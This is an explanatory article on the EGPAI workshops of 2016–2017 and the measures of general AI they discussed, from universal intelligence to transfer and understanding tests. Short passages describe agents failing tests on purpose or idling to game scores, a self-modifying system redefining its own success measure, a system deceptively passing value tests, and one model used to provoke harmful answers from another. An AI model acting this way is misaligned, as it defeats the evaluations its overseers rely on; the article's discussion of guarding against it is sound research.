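# The Evaluating General-Purpose AI (EGPAI) workshops of 2016 and 2017

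## The two workshops, their organisers and what followed them

Evaluating General-Purpose AI (EGPAI) was a pair of research workshops on how to test artificial intelligence systems meant to handle many different tasks. The first took place in The Hague in August 2016, alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI), and the second in Melbourne on 20 August 2017, alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Their subject lay between computer science and psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities.

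Researchers usually compare AI systems using a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with an agreed scoring method. A benchmark for image classification might consist of labelled photographs, with the score being the share that a program labels correctly. That score is most of what someone needs to know about a system that will only sort photographs. It is much less useful if the system will later have to plan deliveries too, because a high score on one task may come entirely from knowledge the designers built in for that task. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, added that a system facing unforeseen tasks has to keep learning, which a test at one moment cannot measure.

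The lack of good tests may also have held back research. *CommAI* (2017), a proposal for a test platform, noted that most work in the field went into important but narrow applications such as machine translation. It attributed this largely to the lack of an objective way to measure progress towards anything broader.

The workshops used "general-purpose AI" to mean a system that can learn a wide variety of tasks, including some that nobody has thought of when the system goes into use. Article 3(63) of the European Union's AI Act has since defined a general-purpose AI model in law, and *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) breaks the definition into four elements: training on a large amount of data, self-supervision at scale (learning from raw data without human labels), significant generality, and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. None of these requires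 the model to keep learning after release, so a language model whose parameters are then fixed can meet the legal definition, but the people at EGPAI would have wanted to know how quickly it learns something new.

Policy documents use a slightly looser definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks, and excludes self-driving cars as too narrow. The 2017 workshop, by contrast, invited papers on autonomous agents of any kind, including robots.

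### The test platforms of 2016

The first workshop took place as software companies were releasing large collections of test tasks. Most of these used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and the next observation, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward. In a video game, the observation is the picture on the screen, the action is a button press and the reward is the change in the score. A chess program could receive no reward until the game ends and then +1 for a win. Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues remarked in *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (2017), a report for the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, that seemingly every possible task fits this scheme.

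Their survey of the platforms begins with the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari 2600 console games. Researchers used it to compare quite different learning methods on equal terms, but it had few games, and agents became overspecialised in them. The Video Game Definition Language avoids this problem by letting researchers generate new two-dimensional arcade games from a flexible set of rules.

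OpenAI Gym gave many kinds of task a common programming interface, from classic control problems and simulated robots to board games and the shooter Doom. It also included a web service for comparing results. Formally, its tasks are partially observable Markov decision processes, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action, but the agent sees only part of that state. OpenAI Universe had the more ambitious aim of covering anything a person can do at a computer. Its agents read the pixels of the screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse, and its release at the time contained 1,000 environments.

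Microsoft's Project Malmo let researchers build their own 3D tasks inside the game Minecraft, ranging from navigation and survival to collaboration. DeepMind Lab gave an agent a first-person view of a 3D world, where its tasks included navigating mazes and playing laser tag. Facebook's CommAI-env had no images. A learner exchanged individual bits with an environment that set gradually harder tasks, such as counting, memorising a list and answering questions about it, or following directions given in text. The hope was to teach a system from scratch until it could communicate with people.

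There were plenty of tasks, but Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors saw no order among them. They wrote that the platforms taken together had "no clear criteria for inclusion, exclusion, or relative weight". A suite might contain a hundred mazes and one language task because mazes are easy to generate, and its average score would then mostly reflect performance on mazes. The researchers compared the situation to the early years of psychometrics, before psychologists had brought some order to the range of human tasks and abilities.

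### The Hague, 2016

ECAI 2016 had the theme "AI for human values" and ran from 29 August to 2 September. *2nd Call for workshops at ECAI 2016* (Dignum, 2016) reserved the first two days for workshops. EGPAI took place on the second day, 30 August, according to Monash University's catalogue entry for one of its papers, *Historical account of computer models solving IQ test problems* (2016). The entry lists Christos Dimitrakakis, José Hernández-Orallo, Claes Strannegård and Kristinn R. Thórisson as editors of the proceedings. Editors of workshop proceedings are very often the organisers, and three of these four organised the 2017 edition, but the entry lists them only as editors and the full 2016 committee is unconfirmed.

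The organisers asked whether existing tasks and benchmarks could serve as a general basis for comparing a broad range of systems, and whether there could be a theory of tasks, or of cognitive abilities, that would make such comparisons more direct. They also asked how an agent's specificity relates to the speed with which it approaches the best possible performance. One would expect a program built for chess to get good at chess sooner than a program built for everything, and the organisers wanted to know how much sooner.

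Their call invited regular papers, position papers and demonstrations of benchmarks or tools, on sixteen suggested topics. Several topics were about test tasks, including how to generate them automatically and how to characterise their difficulty by the energy, time or number of trials they need. Others covered learning and transfer, or borrowing methods from human and animal testing. The most ambitious was universal psychometrics, which aims to measure the abilities of humans, animals and machines within one theory.

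The surviving records contain no complete list of the accepted papers, but at least four can be identified. The IQ paper already mentioned is a two-page summary of a longer review of about thirty programs that attempt intelligence tests, from ANALOGY in the 1960s to Spaun, a simulated brain of 2.5 million neurons. The review also discusses what such tests measure when a machine takes them. "A dynamic intelligence test framework for evaluating AI agents" is in the publication list of Chmait's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Collective Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems* (2017), in which Chmait used formal intelligence tests to score software agents singly and in groups. A group centred on Reykjavik produced the other two, the paper by Bieger and colleagues and one by Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues (2016) on a framework for building physical test tasks from modules.

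Hernández-Orallo and colleagues named a set of "challenging and urgent demands" as the most relevant outcome of the day. Researchers needed to understand how tasks, or classes of tasks, relate to one another, and they needed a sound notion of difficulty for both tasks and environments. They also needed to know how much results depend on the way a test presents observations, rewards and penalties, since two equally able agents might perform very differently if the format suits one of them better. The participants agreed on these problems but had not solved them. The workshop also illustrated how several algorithms compare in their generality.

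### The parallel workshop in Barcelona

On 9 December 2016 a different group met to discuss much the same subject at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) in Barcelona. Marco Baroni of Facebook AI Research and six others organised the meeting. The programme, *Machine Intelligence Workshop @ NIPS 2016* (MAIN@NIPS), lists talks by the machine learning researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake, among others. It also lists a panel on CommAI-env, which the organisers hoped to develop into "the ultimate benchmark for machine intelligence".

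According to the magazine report, the discussion in The Hague had centred on tasks and their difficulty, while the Barcelona speakers discussed the linked questions of what general AI is and how to evaluate it. They agreed that a test should give systems tasks absent from their training and check for compositionality, the ability to recombine skills from earlier tasks to solve a new problem.

The speakers disagreed about where the tasks should come from. Some wanted to derive them from first principles, while others wanted to look at humans and animals but disagreed about whether to imitate the development of an individual or the evolution of a species. Speakers also disagreed about language, as some found it hard to imagine useful AI that people could not talk to and others thought animal intelligence was a more realistic goal.

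The report is an insiders' account of both events, since Baroni was the second of its nine authors and all five organisers of EGPAI 2017 were also among them. The two groups had begun to merge. Baroni and two of his Barcelona co-organisers, Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov, joined the programme committee for Melbourne, as did Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research, who had sat on a Barcelona panel.

### Melbourne, 2017

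The call for papers for EGPAI 2017, the *2nd International Workshop on Evaluating General-Purpose AI*, lists the organisers as Nader Chmait of Monash University, Hernández-Orallo and Fernando Martínez-Plumed of the Technical University of Valencia, Strannegård of Chalmers University of Technology and Thórisson of Reykjavik University. The programme committee had seventeen members. Two invited speakers had agreed by then: David L. Dowe of Monash, and Jan Feyereisl, a senior research scientist at the company GoodAI and executive director of the AI Roadmap Institute. More were to follow.

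Much of the 2017 text came from 2016. The organisers kept fifteen of the sixteen topics, dropping only the evaluation of "artificial personalities". They added a question about how the structure of a cognitive system affects which tasks are easy or hard for it to perform and learn. They also softened an existing question, from how fast an agent reaches optimal performance to how fast it reaches acceptable performance. This change was sensible because nobody knows the optimum for most real tasks.

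The format changed more. Because IJCAI had a special theme on AI and autonomy, the organisers invited papers on robots, software agents and other systems able to operate for long periods in the real world, and planned a panel on the subject. They also planned a session for demonstrating working platforms. Authors could submit original research, surveys, tool papers, position papers or work in progress by 5 May, with a limit of six pages excluding references. A separate track with a June deadline was open only to registered participants in the General AI Challenge, GoodAI's competition on gradual learning, who could describe their approach in two to four pages.

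The call went out before the organisers had selected any papers, so it does not show which of these plans were carried out or who presented. The magazine report does not show this either. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published it on 2 October 2017, six weeks after the Melbourne meeting, but it still describes the meeting as a future event. The organisers summarised the participants' conclusions for 2016, but the report has no comparable summary for 2017.

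### From Valencia to Cambridge

Hernández-Orallo connects most of these events. Well before the workshops, he was working on general tests at Valencia in a project named anYnt. *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) described the project as an attempt to define intelligence tests that are formal, universal, "anytime" and practical to administer. A universal test would suit any subject, biological or artificial, at any level of ability. An anytime test lets the examiner stop at any point and still get an approximate score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. Dowe was a co-author on the project and supervised Chmait's thesis at Monash, so the Valencia and Melbourne groups had ties before either workshop. In 2017 Hernández-Orallo brought his ideas together in a book, *The Measure of All Minds*.

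Hernández-Orallo's formal link with the University of Cambridge began after the Melbourne workshop. He spent a sabbatical in the academic year 2017–2018 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre there, and later became an Associate Fellow, according to the centre's profile page, LCFI's *José Hernández-Orallo*. Neither edition of EGPAI was a Cambridge event. Collaboration with Cambridge was under way by the end of 2017. The philosophy directory PhilPeople lists a 2017 paper, "Mapping Intelligence", that Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and Feyereisl wrote with Stephen Cave, Huw Price, Shahar Avin and others. Hernández-Orallo also helped organise a symposium on kinds of intelligence at NIPS 2017, which he discussed in a podcast episode, TWIML's *Kinds of intelligence*.

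José Hernández-Orallo is now Director of Research at CFI, on partial leave from Valencia. In a statement for a group of researchers concerned with existential risk (Future of Life Institute, *José Hernández-Orallo*), he argues that to use the power of AI responsibly, people need to understand which kinds of intelligence they can create and what those systems' capabilities really mean.

### Later workshops

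A third EGPAI was in preparation for 2018, with the letters now standing for "Evaluating Generality and Progress in Artificial Intelligence". It merged with two workshops on the architecture of general systems to form AEGAP 2018 (*Architectures & Evaluation for Generality, Autonomy & Progress in AI*), scheduled for Stockholm on 13–15 July 2018. Its seventeen-member committee included all five organisers of the Melbourne workshop, as well as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which is separate from CFI. The evaluation half of the call kept many of the old topics and added conversational bots, common sense, the reproducibility of results, and the forecasting of AI progress and its risks.

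Forecasting and policy took up much more of the next event, the workshop on Evaluating Progress in AI (EPAI) at ECAI 2020, which the pandemic delayed until 4 September. Its organisers wanted to help policymakers prepare, and thought the hard part was drawing conclusions about more general AI and its effects on society from scores on narrow tasks. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone spoke about warning signs of transformative progress. Other talks covered an operational definition of AI for the European Commission and test facilities for weeding robots. Hao Song and Peter Flach continued the psychometric theme with a talk on item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing.

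Evaluation Beyond Metrics (EBEM), at IJCAI 2022, returned to measuring abilities. It opened with a talk on comparing intelligence between primate species. One paper tested whether artificial agents understand, as infants come to, that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. Language models were now among the subjects too, with a paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues on using one model to provoke harmful answers from another.

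Hernández-Orallo's home page, which has entries up to 2026, lists no further workshop under the EGPAI name, but he has continued to work on AI evaluation. He co-organised a Next Turing Tests conference at King's College, Cambridge, runs an International Programme on AI Evaluation, and gave a talk at Stanford in November 2025 on eleven things not to measure in AI. "Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics", a recent article of his in *Communications of the ACM*, has nearly the same title as the workshops. He has also joined the scientific panel of the EU AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models as EU law defines them.

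## Choosing and weighting the tasks in a general test

The 2016 platforms supplied over a thousand tasks but no rule for how much each should count. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argued in their 2017 report that one cannot simply ask a general system to do well at all possible tasks, because the notion of all tasks is meaningless without a probability distribution over them. Infinitely many tasks are possible, so they cannot all have the same positive weight, and any finite test will contain some kinds of task more often than others. Whoever builds the test therefore chooses a weighting, knowingly or not. The report mentioned three candidates: favour tasks with short descriptions, spread the weight over levels of difficulty, or sample the tasks that humans and other animals face every day.

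### Universal intelligence

The first option comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who surveyed informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbol π stands for the agent and μ for an environment, including the rewards that define the agent's goal. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1, because Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The sum runs over every such environment that a computer could simulate, and the result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

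K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because they wanted agents to benefit, on average, from using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, which is the correct answer on an IQ test, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

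The formula gives sensible answers for some simple cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very well in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all others, so its Υ is very low. A crude learner that remembers which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by 2^(−K), and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

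### The anytime test

Nobody can administer the formula as it stands, because it requires infinitely many environments and infinite time in each, and no algorithm can compute K. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) addressed these problems in *Measuring universal intelligence* to develop a practical anytime test.

They began by restricting the environments. Rewards run from −1 to +1, and an environment must be balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random has an expected total reward of zero. It must also be reward-sensitive, meaning that at every point the agent's choice of actions over a set number of steps can affect its reward. This rules out environments that give the same reward whatever the agent does, and those with dead ends where its actions no longer affect the reward. It also rules out many board games, such as draughts, where a player can reach positions in which every move loses.

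For K they substituted a computable measure, the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of its longest response time over a limited number of steps. With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that never needs more than 1,024 computation steps to respond has complexity 30. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Set the complexity level to 1 and the time allowed to a very small value, such as a microsecond.
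2. Pick an unused environment whose complexity is at most the current level and no more than 1 below it. If none is left, raise the level by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent interact with it until the time runs out, and record its average reward.
4. Multiply the complexity level by 1 plus half that reward. An average of 0.6 at level 4 raises the level to 5.2, and an average of −0.5 lowers it to 3.
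5. Increase the time allowed by half and return to step 2.

The examiner can stop the test at any time, and the score is the mean of the rewards from all the environments used. A longer test gives a better estimate because it averages over more environments and gives the agent more time to learn in each. A capable agent also reaches more complex environments in a longer test.

One example environment is a 9 × 9 grid on which two objects, Good and Evil, move in repeating patterns. The agent gets a higher reward the closer it is to Good and the further it is from Evil. In one of the simplest versions, Good always moves left and Evil always moves right. The reward is above 0.5 only on Good's own square, so an agent that wanders until it gets such a reward and then keeps moving left will average close to 1.

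Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also tried to prevent cheating. An agent might fail on purpose to get back to easy environments, but the difficulty level falls only in proportion to negative rewards, which count towards the score. An agent might also get lucky early and then stop acting, so their averaging rule discards more of its latest actions the longer it stays idle. If it makes ten moves in the first half of its time and then does nothing, it gets credit for only the first five.

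Starting at a microsecond lets the test assess very fast software as well as people, but it puts people at a disadvantage. The first 35 environments last less than a second each and take about three seconds in all. A one-hour test can complete 52 environments, so someone who needs a second to react would score zero in two thirds of them. An examiner who knows something about the subject can start with longer times, but two subjects who start at different speeds don't take quite the same test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe left open how long it would take to assess a human or an ape reliably.

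### Complexity or difficulty

The adaptive procedure was partly a response to Legg and Hutter's weights, which heavily favour the simplest environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimated that the roughly 16 environments of complexity 4 or less would have about 95% of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, also criticises the weights because performance on environments of complexity 100 or less determines nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

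In his 2017 book, Hernández-Orallo proposed distributing the weight by difficulty, which he measured as the complexity of a task's simplest solution. This can be very different from the complexity of the task. Legg and Hutter themselves gave the example of an environment with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent can solve this task by doing nothing, even though the environment takes a long description.

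Hernández-Orallo also required the tasks at each level to have diverse solutions. Otherwise a level could fill up with tasks that look different but can all be solved with the same trick, and an agent that knew the trick would appear to have mastered the level.

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has three environments with complexities 2, 3 and 5, and that they also happen to stand at three different levels of difficulty:

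| Complexity | Legg and Hutter's weight | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Total with these weights** | | **0.256** | **0.228** |
| **Average with equal weight per difficulty level** | | **0.43** | **0.70** |

Agent A beats agent B under Legg and Hutter's weights because of a single good result in the simplest environment. If each difficulty level counts equally, B wins easily. Most people would probably call B more capable, but the equal weights are an additional choice, because measuring difficulty orders the tasks but doesn't determine how much each level should count.

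Legg and Hutter had considered and rejected weighting environments by difficulty. They imagined a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn, handing over the note after every yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will be saying yes every time, without knowing that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who had missed the pattern might survive by luck. They concluded that a test should reward the choices most likely to succeed given the evidence, even when these turn out badly. They argued that the environment's complexity should set the weight, because an agent applies Occam's razor to its hypotheses about the environment and not to possible solutions. This is a good argument for including many simple environments, but a less convincing one for giving a handful of them nearly all the weight.

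The third option, sampling the tasks of daily life, would make a score easier to interpret, because it would predict how well a system handles the kinds of problems that living things face. It would also bring back the bias that Legg and Hutter were trying to avoid, because someone would have to decide whose daily life to sample, and different living things face very different tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mentioned the idea in a single sentence and did not develop it.

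### Three objections

The simplest objection is that K cannot be computed. Confirming that a program is the shortest one producing some output requires knowing what every shorter program does, including those that may never halt. Legg and Hutter replied that they were offering a definition, and that a definition can be useful without being directly measurable. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, though they can check for only some kinds of regularity.

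A practical way round the problem is to count running time as part of complexity, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe did. Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-test used a similar measure to grade letter series. The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12 and continues with g. People's C-test results correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test, which is decent evidence that a computable substitute can work, at least for this narrow kind of problem.

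The dependence on the reference machine is more serious. Such a machine is in effect a programming language, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so changing machines changes K by at most the translator's length. Legg and Hutter found this somewhat reassuring. But K is an exponent in their formula, so a translator of 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

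Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that with a suitable reference machine any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI arbitrarily close to the minimum. One such policy is always pressing the left button. An environment can be constructed that behaves normally as long as the agent presses left, but gives no further reward once it does anything else. Some reference machines give this environment enormous weight. Always pressing left is then close to the best possible policy, because any deviation forfeits nearly all the reward. The paper calls the measure "entirely subjective", although Hutter had himself devised AIXI and co-written the 2007 definition.

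These are worst cases, and nobody would choose such a machine in good faith. Legg and Hutter had suggested allowing only simple reference machines and expected that switching between them would make little difference to the ranking of highly capable agents, but they admitted that no elegant solution existed. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued that the choice matters less as a test uses more environments and more steps in each. They considered Bill Hibbard's proposal to leave out all environments below some minimum complexity, which would make the choice matter even less, but they saw no clear way to set the threshold and noted that weak agents need the easy environments. The 2015 theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it would take experiments to find out how much results for real agents differ between two reasonable machines.

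A third worry is that randomly generated environments have little structure worth learning. On many reference machines, an environment that repeats the same observation and reward for ever is among the most probable. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe pointed out that longer programs do not necessarily produce better environments. An environment might contain an intricate puzzle that an agent can reach only by one particular sequence of n two-way choices. An agent exploring at random would find the puzzle with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, and would otherwise see something trivial. They proposed filters to remove the useless environments, but filtering cannot make the others resemble anything in the world, so they also proposed richer classes of environment, with varied spaces and other agents moving around in them.

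### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into working software, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They avoided calculating K by generating a sample of programs, choosing each program's bits at random. A particular program of length l then has probability 2^(−l), so shorter programs turn up more often, in the proportion the formula requires. Legg and Veness ran the agent once in the environment each sampled program defined and took the unweighted average of its rewards. This differs slightly from the original definition, because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, not only the shortest.

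Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for writing a random symbol. They chose BF because any random string of its symbols can easily be turned into a valid program. Each environment had 1,000 computation steps to respond to an action, and they discarded the about 10% of programs that ran over. They also deleted pointless code and discarded programs that contained no instruction to read input or write output.

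The first bit of each program determined whether the sign of all its rewards was reversed. Running every program both ways gave random behaviour a score of zero and made the estimates less noisy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a similar symmetry for the original measure, where rewards run from 0 to 1 and a random agent scores 1/2. Legg and Veness also grouped the programs by length and by the patterns of symbols they contained, and sampled most heavily from the groups whose results varied most, which made the estimation about four times as efficient.

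Legg and Veness used the test to score several artificial agents, so universal intelligence has a usable approximation, but its environments are still tiny abstract puzzles. They noted that a machine based on Lisp, a language built around lists, would favour environments with list structure. For agents meant to work in the real world, they thought the best complex machine would closely resemble that world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. The probability of meeting a given challenge in the test would then match its probability in life. This is nearly the third option again, and they postponed it because such a machine would be much harder to build.

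### The Artificial Intelligence Quotient of 2025

Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, start from existing tests and measure how complex each one is and how much it differs from the others. The name and abbreviation are close to Legg and Veness's, but the method is quite different. Pereyda and Holder represent each test as a point, with its distance from the origin showing the test's complexity and its distance from another point showing how dissimilar the two tests are. They then move each point towards the origin according to the agent's performance on that test, from 0 to 1. The agent's score is the volume of the smallest convex shape that encloses the resulting points and the origin.

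Pereyda and Holder measure a test's complexity by training a pool of neural networks of random sizes on it and recording the smallest network that reaches each level of performance. The complexity is the area under the resulting curve. This measure is close to what Hernández-Orallo calls difficulty, since it depends on the size of the simplest solution found.

Dissimilarity is measured by training a system on mixtures of two tests in varying proportions. If the tests have much in common, performance on the mixtures should lie near a straight line between the results for each test alone. The area between that line and the actual results is the dissimilarity. A duplicate test occupies the same position as the original and adds no volume. This prevents mazes from dominating a suite that contains a hundred mazes and one language task.

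They first checked the two measures on small, familiar datasets. Complexity rose with the number of classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and stayed constant when they added copies of the same images to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of information used for comparison, grew with every copy. The dissimilarity was 0.00017 between MNIST and itself, and 0.018 between MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Their first suite combined four image datasets with two versions of CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart. This suite captured only about two dimensions of the space.

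A second suite had 16 variations on a three-dimensional CartPole, with changes such as a heavier cart, a longer pole or wind. Single-layer networks had respectable average scores but almost no volume. Pereyda and Holder inferred that these networks did well only on tests that were easy or very similar to each other. They then compared four adaptive systems from other institutions with their own baseline on three of the variations. The baseline had the lowest average but did not rank last on the quotient. They took this as a sign that some of the other systems generalised less well than expected.

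The new ranking may have a simpler explanation. When a suite has as many dimensions as tests, the shape has one corner at the origin and one at each test, and its volume is proportional to the product of the agent's scores. Complexity and dissimilarity then multiply every agent's result by the same constant, so they cannot affect the ranking. In the three-environment example above, A's product is 0.036 and B's is 0.288, whatever the complexities. Ranking by product favours systems that perform evenly across tests. The comparison used a relative measure on which the baseline should score about 0.5 on every test, giving a product of 0.125. A rival scoring 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 would average 0.52, which is better than the baseline, but its product would be only 0.10. The new ranking may therefore show only that some systems had uneven results. Complexity and dissimilarity can affect the order once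 there are more tests than dimensions, which is where the method would be most useful.

Pereyda and Holder also acknowledge that dissimilarity depends on which agents they use to measure it and that there is no absolute scale of complexity, so scores from different suites are hard to compare. They describe most of the tasks in their first suite as trivial for modern AI and leave language models to future work. Computing time may be an obstacle to that work, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of tests, and even this study had an allocation of roughly 950,000 hours.

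## Measuring how a system learns and transfers knowledge

A single test can't show how a system changes, however carefully the tasks are chosen and weighted, and Bieger and colleagues regarded change as what defines a general-purpose system. Two systems might both score 60% today, but after a month of use one might score 90% and the other still 60%. Most proposals since the Turing test of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, had measured ability at a single point in time. Universal intelligence is a partial exception, because an agent that learns quickly collects more reward. But the total reward doesn't show how much came from learning and how much from what the agent knew at the start.

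The right test also depends on who will use the results. A buyer with one job in mind only needs to know whether the system can do it, and a set of representative cases will show that. Developers need a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses, such as its ability to reason by analogy or ignore distractions, so they know what to improve. A teacher could use the same profile to choose a training method, and an adversary could use it to plan an attack. Testing whether people can trust a system is hardest, because users will put a general system in situations that nobody foresaw when it was tested.

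### Performance, adaptivity and robustness

Bieger and colleagues wanted tests to cover performance, adaptivity, robustness and understanding. They thought performance should include efficiency as well as accuracy. Researchers often ignore efficiency, which is how much time, energy and knowledge a system needs to reach a given standard.

To describe adaptivity, they wrote P(X, A, K) for the performance of system A on task X when it has knowledge K. Training changes K. A system that starts with knowledge K₀ and trains on X from time t₀ to time tₙ ends up with new knowledge, K₁ for short. The simplest measure of transfer is how well it then does on a different task, Y:

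P(Y, A, K₁)

This is the raw performance transfer from X to Y. It is ambiguous on its own, since a system might do well on Y because training on X helped or because Y is easy. The examiner therefore also needs to know how the system does after training only on Y.

Another of their measures, composite time transfer, is the total time the system needs to reach performance level p on Y if it trains on X first:

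T(Y, A, K₁; p) + (tₙ − t₀)

The first term is the time spent on Y and the second is the time already spent on X. Suppose a system needs 100 hours to learn to drive a lorry. After 30 hours in a car it needs only 50 in the lorry, so the total falls to 80. After 60 hours in a car it might need 45 in the lorry. The car lessons still shorten the lorry training, but the total of 105 hours is more than the system would need if it started in the lorry. A teacher could use this measure to decide whether to split a task into parts and teach them separately.

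Learning a new skill can also affect older ones. Ideally, learning a new language would make a system better at the languages it already knows, but many machine learning systems lose the ability to do old tasks when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An examiner can detect it by retesting the system on an old task after it has trained on a new one.

Robustness is how well a system copes as conditions get worse or less familiar. The examiner can add noise to a system's sensors, give it distracting extra tasks or disable one of its components, and plot how its performance falls. Bieger and colleagues wanted a system to degrade gracefully, notice that something was wrong and perhaps ask for help. They thought it unrealistic to demand that it never break down. A graph may not be enough to judge this, because a sudden drop to zero could mean either that the system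 started behaving erratically or that it sensibly shut itself down. Someone has to look at its behaviour to find out which.

### Understanding and values

High performance doesn't guarantee understanding. Bieger and colleagues pointed to neural networks that recognised images about as well as people in some cases but could be fooled by nonsense pictures or slight changes to familiar ones. In their theory, a system understands something to the extent that it has accurate and complete models of its parts and of how they relate to each other and to other things. They proposed four tests, each with a score from 0 to 1:

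- **Predict.** The system says what will happen next, or fills in missing facts from known ones. Correlations are often enough for this. Someone who has noticed that storms follow a falling barometer can predict storms without knowing what causes them.
- **Achieve goals.** The system produces a plan that works. This takes knowledge of causes, because holding the barometer's needle in place will not prevent a storm. Asking for a plan avoids testing whether the system can operate a particular set of controls.
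- **Explain.** The system says why something happened. A model can predict well while misrepresenting the causes, so Bieger and colleagues considered this a stronger requirement than prediction.
- **Recreate.** The system describes how to produce the phenomenon in enough detail to reproduce its essential features, as a chef's recipe does for a cake. They thought this was perhaps the strongest evidence of all.

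A thorough assessment needs all four, because a system could pass any one of them without much understanding. They considered explanation the hardest to test, since most systems then could not explain themselves and their inner workings were hard to interpret. Language models now give explanations on request, but an examiner still has to check whether an explanation matches the process that produced the answer.

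Bieger and colleagues cared about the tests partly for safety reasons. They thought a general system should adapt its behaviour to new situations but not "the core of its values". Otherwise, a future system able to modify itself might improve its score by changing how it measures success, which would be progress only by its own new standard. They suggested that if a system understands human values, people can be relatively confident that it will weigh the right considerations in situations nobody foresaw. This doesn't quite follow, because a good con artist also understands what the victim values and could pass all four tests on the subject. Checking that a system's values stay fixed would also require evidence about what it is trying to do. The paper's only suggestion for this, made briefly, is to infer the system's goals from its behaviour, a method that tends to assume the system is fairly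 competent at pursuing them.

### Task theory and FraMoTEC

Most of these measures depend on what Bieger and colleagues called a "yet-to-be-invented task theory". To average learning speed over many tasks, an examiner has to correct for each task's size and complexity. To measure robustness against unfamiliar conditions, the examiner has to know how much one task differs from another. They hoped the theory would make both possible. They thought it futile to look for one standard set of tests for every system, and wanted researchers to be able to use the theory to build the right test for each question.

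In *FraMoTEC* (2016), Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues wrote that such a theory should let researchers compare tasks, describe them at different levels of detail, break them into parts, characterise their complexity, estimate the resources they require and construct new ones to specification. Engineers can often do this in their own fields, where they know which parameters matter and vary them methodically, but AI researchers had no comparable knowledge of their test tasks.

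FraMoTEC was an early prototype, written in Python, of a construction kit for physical tasks. Its basic building block is an object with a position, a velocity and a mass. Motors push objects, and sensors report their values, with optional noise. Transitions are rules for how things change. Some come from simple physics, such as friction, and the designer adds others, such as a car getting lighter as it burns fuel. The designer can group these parts into reusable systems. Goals specify the values that certain objects must reach, how precisely and by when.

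The simplest example is a car race along a straight line. The designer can turn it into a parking task by requiring the car to stop between two points. The designer can also add a second dimension, or vary the starting position so that a learner can't memorise a single case. The agent's body counts as part of the environment, so the test assesses only the controller, which makes the decisions.

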